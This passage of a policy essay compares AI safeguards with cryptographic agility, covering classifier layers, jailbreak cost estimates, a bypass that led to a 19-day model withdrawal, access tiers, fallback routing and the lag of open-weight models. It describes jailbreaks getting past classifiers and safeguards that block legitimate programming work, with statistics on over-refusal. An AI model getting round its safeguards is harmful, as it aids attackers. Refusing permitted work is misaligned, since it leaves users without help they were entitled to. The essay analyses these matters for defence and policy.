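Anthropic's experience supports using layers that work differently. Cunningham and colleagues combined an ordinary classifier, which reads text, with a probe, a much simpler classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity. The probe's scores agreed with the classifier's less than two ordinary classifiers' scores agreed with each other, although all were trained on the same kind of data. Together, the classifier and probe also let fewer attacks through than either alone. The test used a collection of past attacks, so it is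 weaker evidence about attackers who target both at once.

Independence between layers may become harder to achieve as AI improves. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research on many pairs of models showing that models make more similar errors as they become more capable. If so, a developer that upgrades all its classifiers to stronger models could improve every layer and still gain less than it expected from combining them. Cryptographers face the same problem when both halves of a hybrid scheme depend on related mathematics, but they can at least choose algorithms from different branches of mathematics.

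### What a proof can cover

A safeguard proven to resist every attack of a certain kind would need no margin against that kind. Researchers have such proofs for some classifiers, but only for narrowly defined attacks. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed how to guarantee, with high confidence, that small changes to a picture would not change an image classifier's answer. On a standard set of photographs, their system gave a correct and guaranteed answer for 49% of images. The guarantee covered changes no larger, by a common measure of distance, than altering one colour in one pixel by half its range.

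For text, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a similar guarantee in 2023. Their method runs a filter on a prompt several times, each time with more of the ending removed. If the filter recognises a harmful request when it appears alone, an attacker cannot hide that request by adding text up to a fixed length at the end. This guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, or requests that the filter would miss even without added text.

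"Small change" has a clear meaning for pixels but not for ideas. People can ask for the same dangerous information in countless ways, and no one has a mathematical definition that includes all of them but excludes ordinary chemistry homework. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) also proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some models no filter much faster than the model itself can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

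### Rough figures or none

Ehghaghi and colleagues think defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, not impossible. On that view, a rough cost estimate is still useful. When Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind their dollar estimates, the amounts changed several-fold but the ranking of the models stayed the same. Someone choosing between Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 can therefore see which is better protected without knowing whether a jailbreak for Grok costs $58 or $300.

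The case against publishing figures is that readers will read too much into them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls its results "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and warns that its dollar figures are not market prices. Even so, the "over $14,000" figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol mostly reflects how long FAR.AI searched, though it sounds like a property of the models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro get the same figure for biology because the random search found no universal jailbreak there either. More failed attacks would have raised the figure without any change to the models.

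Rough margins seem defensible for comparing safeguards that the same testers attacked in the same way at about the same time. They are much harder to defend as forecasts. A claim that safeguards will hold for a year depends on nobody publishing a jailbreak in that time, and a red team spending 2,000 hours without finding one is weak evidence that nobody will.

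## How quickly can a broken safeguard be replaced?

If someone is likely to publish a jailbreak eventually, a safeguard's value over a year depends partly on how fast the developer can replace it. The equivalent in cryptography is crypto-agility, the ability to replace cryptographic algorithms while systems keep running. Barker and colleagues at NIST surveyed ways to achieve it in a December 2025 paper, which they updated on 29 June 2026 without changing the definition.

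### What crypto-agility requires

An organisation first needs an inventory of what cryptography it uses and where. A hospital can't replace an old algorithm in its scanners if nobody knows the scanners use it. Barker and colleagues suggest starting with the most valuable data and working outward to the software, hardware and communication protocols that protect it.

Programmers also need to keep algorithms separate from the applications that use them. An email program can call a shared library to encrypt a message without containing any encryption code itself, so an administrator can change the algorithm in one place. The administrator can also set finer rules, such as allowing the program to decrypt old files with Triple DES but not to encrypt new ones with it.

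Two computers can communicate securely only if they have an algorithm in common, so when they connect, they compare the algorithms each supports and choose the best one they share. This negotiation lets upgraded machines use a new algorithm with each other and an old one with everybody else. But it also allows downgrade attacks, in which someone interferes with the negotiation so that both sides settle on a weak algorithm. Designers have to protect the negotiation against tampering, and they should remove old algorithms once NIST or another authority disallows them.

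Barker and colleagues warn against offering too many options, because rarely used code can hide bugs that attackers exploit.

### Why replacing an algorithm takes decades

NIST has good reason to want faster replacements. By the late 1990s, the 56-bit keys of DES were short enough that attackers could plausibly try them all. In 1999 the US government introduced Triple DES, which applies DES three times, as a temporary solution. Its permanent successor, AES, became a standard in 2001, but NIST did not disallow Triple DES until 2024, 23 years later.

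Replacing SHA-1 will take even longer. Some protocols had to keep accepting SHA-1 signatures after NIST's 2010 deadline because older systems couldn't produce any other kind. NIST now recommends moving away from SHA-1 completely by the end of 2030, 25 years after researchers first found a weakness in it.

These delays occur mostly because people depend on each other's equipment. A server operator may know an algorithm is weak but leave it on because some customers cannot connect without it. Some devices have the algorithm built into a chip, so replacing it means buying new devices.

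Barker and colleagues note that cryptographic algorithms rarely fail without warning, which makes slow transitions to new ones more tolerable. Jailbreaks often come without warning, so AI developers need to respond much faster.

### Changing a classifier without changing the model

Hosted AI safeguards have rough counterparts to several of these practices. Anthropic describes the classifiers around Claude Fable 5 as separate AI systems, so the company can retrain them without retraining the model. Refusal training is harder to replace because it is part of the model. In either case, the developer makes the change on its own computers, so most users don't have to install anything.

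Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company replaced a biology classifier. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Staff then rewrote the rules that tell the classifier what to block, asked experts for comments, prepared new training data and retrained it. They also checked that it still generally caught harmful requests. The new classifier launched on 7 August, and biology questions went to a weaker model about 85% less often.

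Improving a filter that blocked too much took 59 days from launch. The improvement was planned, so an emergency replacement might be much quicker.

### Nineteen days in June

The best-documented emergency began a few days after Fable 5's release. Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and, on 12 June, ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

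The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Because the company could not check users' nationality in real time, it withdrew both models from everyone that day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that by 30 June the company had trained a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that the government had lifted the order. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

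| Problem | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Government order to restrict access | Withdrew both models from all customers | Same day |
| Complaints about a hidden safeguard | Made it visible to users | Within 2 days of launch |
| Bypass in Amazon's report | Trained a new classifier and restored Fable 5 | 19 days after the order |
| Biology filter that blocked too much | Retrained the classifier | 59 days after launch |

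The 19 days included talks with the government and a joint review of the evidence, so training the classifier probably took less time. The full 19 days is still well within the one-month deadline in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. In the earlier worked example, an attacker with a universal jailbreak needed 20 days, so a 19-day response would have been just in time. Withdrawing the model stopped attackers much sooner, but all other users lost access too.

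Anthropic argues that a narrow bypass should not lead to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. All eight models the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If that result is right, taking Fable 5 offline prevented little harm. But the government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so outsiders have mostly heard Anthropic's side.

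Response time has a large effect on how often attackers have a working jailbreak. Suppose serious jailbreaks appear at random, on average once every 100 days, and each works for T days before the developer blocks it. The chance that at least one works at any given moment is:

> 1 − e^(−T/100)

Attackers have a working jailbreak about 1% of the time with a one-day response, 17% with a 19-day response, and 26% with a 30-day response. The response time is counted from when an attacker first has the jailbreak, so one that goes unnoticed for six months counts as more than 180 days, however quickly the developer then patches it.

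### Finding out that a safeguard has failed

How quickly a developer can patch a jailbreak also depends on how soon it hears about it. On 12 June the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, and the company had to work out which report had probably led to the order. Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

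Anthropic says it will start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. It gives no deadline for finishing that work or for fixing less severe jailbreaks.

Bounties don't always find a weakness before launch. A private bounty on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions but no jailbreaks, according to SC Media, yet a bypass that Amazon reported led to the model's withdrawal three days after release. The bypass was narrow, and Anthropic considers it minor, so this doesn't show that the bounty missed anything catastrophic. But a bounty's rules determine what testers look for, and governments may worry about something else.

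Developers can also look for misuse in live traffic. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that since 9 June it has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days. Staff can search these recent conversations when someone reports a new technique. SecurityWeek reports that after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. Such searches help, but they can miss a disguised request for the same reason the classifier did.

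Keeping data also conflicts with some customers' need for privacy. Anthropic is introducing a system that stores conversations on the customer's infrastructure and runs automated monitoring there. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its current model, says that until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retained. If someone at a company using that option used a jailbreak last week, Anthropic presumably couldn't find it by searching stored conversations.

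Account bans are quick, but they help only if the developer notices the attacker in time and the attacker can't easily return. In GAO's test, one company suspended the investigators only after they had finished. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* (September 2026) says that people trying to copy a model's abilities into their own models often use thousands of fake accounts. Banning accounts one at a time does very little to stop them.

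That announcement also describes a fix that ran into the same compatibility problem as SHA-1. Anthropic blocked a publicly documented copying technique, but only for accounts created from that day on. Existing accounts could keep using the technique for the time being because the change would break some customers' software. This exemption ends with future models, so the delay should be much shorter than 25 years.

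### One model with two sets of safeguards

A developer can also give different users different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) presents two products built on the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has more permissive safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the safeguards as the only difference between the two products.

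Limiting access to applicants a company has checked helps with requests that are useful to both attackers and defenders. A bank's security team and a thief might ask for the same exploit in the same words, so a classifier that reads only the text cannot reliably tell them apart. Checking applicants gives the company information that the classifier doesn't have. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to block such requests until it had better ways of limiting access to people it trusted.

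Anthropic's email to a successful applicant, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limits the approval to one organisation and the uses that organisation described. Anthropic can narrow or revoke the approval, and it still blocks activities such as mass data theft. An Anthropic help page lists separate "Defense Access" and "Red Team Access", so the company can also vary what approved users may do.

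Access tiers give a developer more choices in an emergency. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations, five days before the public got Fable 5 back. Mythos 5 had weaker safeguards, but it returned first because Anthropic knew who would be using it. Restricted access can also give the developer more time before a general release. Axios reports that Anthropic first limited a model of this class to a handful of organisations, then offered a safeguarded public version less than three months later.

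Attackers may be able to get past tiers without breaking the public safeguards, because stealing an approved user's account or bribing an employee could be easier than finding a jailbreak. Anthropic's contractors had unfiltered access for 11 months, so they did not need a jailbreak either. That was partly a record-keeping failure, since a developer with an up-to-date list of which safeguards ran on which platforms should have noticed the gap.

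### Downgrades and old models

Anthropic deliberately sends suspicious requests to an older model, whereas cryptographers worry about attackers forcing a connection back to an old algorithm. For most Claude applications, Fable 5.2 passes flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

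Sending a request to Opus 4.8 is less alarming than a cryptographic downgrade. An attacker who forces a bank's connection back to a broken cipher can read the same secrets that the strong cipher would have protected, whereas an attacker whose request ends up with Opus 4.8 gets help from a less capable model. But if Opus 4.8 turns out to have the dangerous ability, patching Fable's classifiers won't help.

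Old models can also remain available. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026) reproduces a block message from April 2026 that suggested switching to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the previous year. This is reasonable advice for a frustrated programmer, and probably harmless if the old model can't do much damage. But if a developer patches its newest model and leaves an equally useful older one unpatched, attackers can switch to the older one. Cryptographers' advice to remove disallowed algorithms seems to apply here too, although many customers would object to losing a model their software depends on.

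### Fixing one attack and leaving its relatives

Hosted safeguards change faster than cryptographic algorithms mainly because one company controls them. Anthropic's new classifier could start working without millions of users having to install it. But when Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic still had to re-enable it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms.

A quick patch, such as retraining a classifier, usually achieves less than a new algorithm. Moving from DES to AES eliminated the short keys that made DES weak. A retrained classifier is still the same kind of safeguard, and it may miss attacks similar to the one that prompted the update.

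Anthropic's 99% figure refers to the specific technique in Amazon's report, and the company gives no figure for variations of it. Clymer and colleagues' proposed test of patching would help measure how well the protection extends to them. Even with the original technique, a persistent attacker could still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and a hundred blocked attempts should also draw attention to the account.

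Some jailbreaks may have no quick fix. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows a higher rating for a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental ability of the model and will take a long time to patch. The developer would then have to choose between leaving the weakness open, blocking a much wider range of requests, and withdrawing the model.

### What stricter filters cost

Blocking a wider range of requests is the easiest way to respond quickly, but it also blocks more requests from legitimate users. Anthropic uses "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests it blocks to be more certain of catching harmful ones. This margin measures how many extra requests the filter stops, whereas a security margin measures how much work an attacker must do. Anthropic made the safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifier it trained in June then flagged harmless coding and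 debugging requests even more often.

Benchmarks give a rough idea of how much stricter safeguards reduce a model's usefulness. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming ability, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, while Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model with stricter safeguards, scored 55.8%. Fable 5.1 therefore completed about a twelfth fewer tasks. According to paddo, those tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

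The newer pair did better on a different test, Terminal-Bench-Science, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. A difference that small could easily be chance, since Anthropic reported a standard error of about four points per model when it ran the same benchmark in September. These scores also don't show that the performance loss on programming tasks has shrunk.

Even a low false-alarm rate can interrupt many long tasks. Suppose an AI agent makes 200 requests while working on a program, each with the same independent chance of a false alarm. At the 0.38% refusal rate of Anthropic's first classifiers, the filter would interrupt 53% of such tasks at least once, and at the newer version's 0.05% it would interrupt about 10%. As agents take on longer jobs, developers will need lower error rates just to keep interruptions from becoming more common.

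Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less often per session on its coding tool with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. The drop reflects both a more accurate filter and a rule change that lets the public model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, and its safeguards still triggered more often than those of Opus 5.

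Users have complained throughout. Three days after Fable 5's return, Antipov (2026) reported in *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру. «Восставшая из пепла» Claude Fable 5 разочаровала пользователей* that the model was blocking harmless requests from programmers. Complaints can't show how common the problem is, since people whose requests go through have no reason to write about it. But Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would block harmless requests.

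Fable 5 launched with a hidden restriction on helping users develop advanced AI models. Anthropic estimated that this affected only about 0.03% of traffic, but users objected to the secrecy, and the company apologised and made the restriction visible, Fortune (2026) reports. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models records the revision on 11 June, two days after release. Visible blocks are fairer to honest users, who can otherwise mistake a restricted answer for the model's best effort, but they also weaken security by showing attackers which attempts failed.

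Users can apply to Anthropic's cybersecurity programme for fewer restrictions. Anthropic aims to answer within two business days and generally requires applicants to let it retain their data, which reduces their privacy. A two-day wait is short for a company planning a month of security testing but long for an engineer whose website is under attack.

./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post from November, describes how Claude found a security flaw in an engineer's own product before its safeguards stopped the work. The engineer did not want to hand over an identity document and wait several days for a decision that might be no, and fixed the flaw with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. The post argues that criminals can do the same without asking anyone's permission. That argument is weaker when the hosted model can do things no open-weight model can, which is when strict safeguards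 are easiest to justify. In this routine repair, the safeguards delayed a defender and probably did little to stop attackers.

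## When must the replacement begin, and what if it is impossible?

A developer with a hosted model can wait until somebody breaks a safeguard and then replace it, if it can accept some days or weeks of misuse. A hospital that sends encrypted medical records can't wait, because a stranger may already have copied them, and switching to a better algorithm protects only the records sent afterwards. Cryptographers therefore have to start replacing an algorithm before anyone can break it, and they have a simple way to work out how early to start.

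### Mosca's inequality

Attackers can record encrypted traffic now and store it until a quantum computer can break the encryption, a strategy security experts call "harvest now, decrypt later". Collecting the traffic takes access and a lot of storage, but no quantum computer. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order from 22 June, treats such collection by foreign adversaries as a present risk. Victims may never find out, because attackers can copy traffic without disturbing it.

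Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, asked whether the world would be ready in time. Mosca's test compares three lengths of time:

> x + y > z

- x is how many years the data must stay secret.
- y is how many years the migration to new algorithms will take.
- z is how many years remain until attackers can break the old ones.

If the inequality holds, it is already too late to protect some data. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, its migration will take 5, and a large quantum computer will exist in 9. Records sent just before the migration ends in year 5 must stay secret until year 15 but become readable in year 9, so they will be exposed for 10 + 5 − 9 = 6 years. A record sent today will be exposed for only one year.

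Migrating faster would help this hospital, but even an overnight migration would leave yesterday's records exposed for about a year. To protect all its records, the hospital would have had to start migrating six years ago and finish a year ago.

Digital signatures are different because a forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the forgery. A bank that stops accepting RSA signatures the day before such a computer exists is safe from forged ones, so x is close to zero for most signatures, but y may be large. *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) describes findings by MITRE, a US research organisation, that products already ship with post-quantum key exchange while post-quantum signatures lag behind.

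### The deadlines

An earlier US presidential memorandum required all national security systems to resist quantum attack by 2035, according to Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. In March 2026 Google set itself a target of 2029. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* attributes this date to progress in quantum hardware and error correction, and to new estimates of how large a machine an attacker would need. Google also raised the priority of signatures, although it considers the threat to them less immediate than the threat to encrypted traffic, which attackers can already collect to decrypt later.

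The June order then brought the deadlines for the most important civilian federal systems forward to 2030 and 2031, as Ars Technica reported the next day in *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memo known as M-26-15, turned the order into instructions for agencies and gives the remaining systems until 2035. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) lists the targets of other governments and companies.

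| Who | What they should have migrated | By |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK | Critical government systems (milestones vary) | 2028 to 2030 |
| Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare | Everything | 2029 |
| US civilian agencies | Key exchange on priority systems | End of 2030 |
| US civilian agencies | Signatures on priority systems | End of 2031 |
| US civilian agencies | Remaining systems | 2035 |

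Whether these dates are early enough depends on z, which nobody knows. Vought expects that a quantum computer able to break today's encryption may arrive "in the coming decade", while Coker reports warnings from Microsoft and others that it could take less than five years. A message that a priority system sends just before its 2030 deadline will stay secret for one year if the computer arrives at the end of 2031, and for six years if it arrives at the end of 2036. A medical record that has to stay private for thirty years fails the test in both cases, even if the hospital sends it today.

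The deadlines therefore seem to reflect what agencies can manage as much as what protecting the data requires. Vought gives them until 2027 to list their systems and assess the risks, and most priority systems migrate between 2028 and 2030. NIST wrote in October that the dates "leave little margin", and in December the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, called for urgent action after a new US advisory.

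Some old equipment can't run the new algorithms. Vought tells agencies to find these systems and prioritize them for replacement or shutdown. Shutting a system down stops it from producing more traffic, but doesn't protect traffic that somebody has already recorded.

### Applying the inequality to AI

Mosca's inequality is about encryption, but the analogy helps show which AI safeguards a developer can safely fix late.

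For a hosted model, x is zero for any request the model refused, because the attacker has nothing to unlock later. If a safeguard is broken, the developer can replace it or withdraw the model, so the exposure lasts only from the first successful attack until then. But the attacker keeps any answers the model has already given, which may be enough for someone who needs only one plan, as GAO's investigators did.

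For an open-weight model, y is infinite. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it, and attackers have a good reason not to. The inequality then holds whatever the other numbers are. The safeguards have to last as long as the model is dangerous. If a model would be useful to attackers for three years and its safeguards fail after one month, attackers have 35 months to use it.

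A thief who steals a hosted model's weights gets the same kind of permanent copy. Theft is safer for the public than an open release in that fewer people have the copy, at least until the thief sells or publishes it. But the stolen model may be more capable than any open one, and the developer may not know about the theft. A safety case for a hosted model therefore also has to include the claim that nobody will steal the weights.

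### Safeguards inside open weights

The safeguards in recent open-weight models have done badly in tests. In *Security Stress Test*, for example, an old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did somewhat better. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. These results probably understate how easy the model is to misuse, because CAISI tested only attacks made through prompts, and people who run the model themselves can remove its tendency to refuse.

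Other testers had similar results. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks or biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model, also helped develop exploits without refusing in a joint British and American test.

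One alternative is to release a model that never learned the dangerous material. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept their other abilities, and they resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge by further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. These results are much more encouraging than those for refusal training. However, the models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it with the question, and they were small by today's standards.

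Another option is to assume that the safeguards will fail and ask whether the model would be acceptable without them. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. It still performed worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" level of danger. This is an inability case, so no future jailbreak can defeat it, but people with better training methods may be able to make the model more capable in 2028.

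### How far open models trail closed ones

Dangerous abilities have usually appeared first in closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and the delay before an open model matches them gives some protection. Several organisations have measured this delay. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published an estimate based on many benchmarks in October 2025 and another in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes a similar comparison using METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looks up when a closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index.

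The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models using a separate hacking index from Epoch AI.

| Ability | Measured by | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading models | 3 months on average |
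| General | Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January | 4 months on average |
| General | CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| General | Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Length of task | Mozilla, September 2026 | Leading models | 4.4 months |
| Hacking | AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
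| Hacking | Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking for models from most of 2025, so its figure has fallen, but Epoch AI's general figure has risen slightly.

The lag also changes from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open model had appeared. *How far behind are open models?* raises the related problem of which date to assign to a measured gap. DeepSeek R1 matched a result of OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months, but nobody could have known that figure when o1-preview came out. People preparing for a new closed model's abilities need to know how long they have from its release, and past lags are only a guide.

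Open models can also be a short time behind closed models but much less capable, if closed models have just improved a lot. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on a test of developing software exploits, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview, a closed model from April. AISI called the hacking improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 some of the largest it had seen, and warned that its lag figures do not predict whether open models will repeat them.

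General indexes may not measure dangerous abilities well either. Mozilla notes that one widely used index scores Claude Fable 5 as customers receive it, including the fallback to weaker models. An open model could match that score without matching the underlying model at hacking. Raschka also points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

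Attackers who use open models may save money too. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

A hosted model's safeguards need to last roughly as long as the lag, because the model's uplift falls toward zero once an open model offers the same help. With a lag of 4 to 7 months and attackers' capacity doubling every 3.6 months, as in the earlier calculation, a security margin of two to four times would cover steady improvement. That is far more achievable than a margin that lasts ten years. It wouldn't cover a published jailbreak, though, and the public is no safer when the uplift disappears, because the same help is then available from a model that nobody can withdraw.

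### Using the lag to prepare

If dangerous abilities will reach everyone eventually, people can use the time before then to make those abilities less harmful. In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner called this period an "adaptation buffer" and argued for planning around it instead of relying on efforts to stop AI models from spreading. AISI similarly describes the lag in hacking ability as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. The aim is societal resilience, a society's ability to prevent, withstand or recover from attacks even when the attackers have a capable model with no safeguards.

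Restricting access to new models helps give defenders time to prepare. When Anthropic gave a handful of organisations early access to a powerful model, those organisations could find and fix flaws in their software before less careful people had the same tool. If open models lagged by the usual amount, they would have caught up with the April improvements in hacking sometime between August and November 2026. A company that waited until the summer to act would have had little time left.

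*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 AI Snake Oil essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a broader reason to put defences outside the model. The malicious part of a phishing email is usually the web page it links to, which the model never sees. The email itself looks like any other, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message, and they work just as well when the model is open.

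Narayanan and Kapoor would also change the purpose of red teams. They assume that somebody can always misuse a model, so they want testers to find out what attackers will soon be able to do and warn the people who have to defend against it. Such a red team provides useful evidence even when it breaks every safeguard.

The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* agrees with much of this but rejects the general rule. Some safety measures work best in the model and others outside it, so developers and governments have to choose case by case. This seems right, since a spam filter doesn't help against someone growing a pathogen, and removing biology papers from a training set doesn't help against phishing.

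### Harms that arrive before the defence

The plan works only if people can prepare before the lag runs out, which software defenders sometimes can. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch was available to fix half of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting, well within the lag of 4 to 7 months. But about 8% were still open after a year, and an attacker with a capable model can search for the organisations that haven't patched them. A US government review board predicted that vulnerable copies of Log4j, the software with the Log4Shell flaw, would remain in use for a decade or longer.

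Biological defences are slower. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine in December, almost 11 months later. If an open model enabled someone to make a new pathogen 4 to 7 months after a closed model first could, a vaccine developed at that speed would arrive 4 to 7 months too late, even if scientists knew which pathogen to expect and started work the day the closed model gained the ability. Governments and vaccine makers have since set a goal of developing vaccines in 100 days, which is shorter than that lag, but producing and distributing billions of doses takes much longer.

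Cryptographers have had much longer to prepare, 32 years since Shor's discovery. According to Vought, choosing replacement algorithms alone took ten years. NIST still thinks the remaining time is tight. If society needs more than three decades to prepare for a threat it understands well, it will not prepare for every new AI ability in half a year.

Defences that don't depend on the details of the attack are the best way round this problem, because the buffer for them can start as soon as somebody decides to pay for them, even before any model has the dangerous ability. Better ventilation and stocks of good masks would help against natural diseases as well as engineered ones, and basic network security also works against human hackers.

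Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences outside the model impose a great cost on the rest of society while developers collect the profits. They think developers should bear some of that cost but see no legal way to make them. For example, a small hospital may have to pay for security upgrades because a company released a model, even though the hospital had no say in the release.

For harms that are catastrophic and take a long time to defend against, neither a safeguard inside the weights nor a few months of preparation looks sufficient. A developer can still keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model, or withhold the weights until defences exist. Withholding the weights works only while every other developer with a similar model does the same.

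### What closed models can't offer

Open weights have large benefits, some of which come from the same permanence that makes them risky. AISI points out that users can run open models privately, adapt them to their own work, and rely on them without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw them. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June, every customer lost it for 19 days, whereas no one could have taken an open model away from people running it on their own computers.

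Mozilla gives examples of people commercial providers might never have served. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that made them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves where there is no signal, using a model small enough to run on a phone. These models are presumably no use to anyone building a weapon, so a rule aimed at dangerous abilities wouldn't need to affect them.

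Open weights also help with safety. AISI's researchers need them for some of their work, since outsiders usually can't look inside a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models openly, so anyone can check how well the filtering resists attack.

A new open model is best compared with what attackers already have. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference marginal risk, which is close to uplift. In 2024 they judged it low for open models that find software vulnerabilities, but substantial for those that make sexual images of people without their consent. AISI's results suggest that the judgement about vulnerabilities needs revisiting, because models have become much better at hacking since then. The method still makes sense, though, and it implies that an open model no better than existing ones adds little risk.

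This also limits what one country can achieve by restricting open releases. Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. By Raschka's measure, on 3 December the best American open model was 177 days behind the closed frontier, while the best open model from any country, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. If every American open model had been removed that day, the best remaining open model would still have been 93 days behind.

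## What happened when AI systems attacked cryptography itself?

Cryptographers set their migration deadlines by guessing when somebody will build a large quantum computer. In 2026, researchers at three AI companies used AI models to find new weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms without a quantum computer. Nobody has reported any damage from these findings. They are a rare test of how well security margins, cryptographic agility and migration timelines designed for one kind of attacker work against another.

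### HAWK loses 26 bits

HAWK is a digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers. Its international design team includes researchers in the Netherlands (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). On 14 May, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to the third round of a competition for additional signature standards (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

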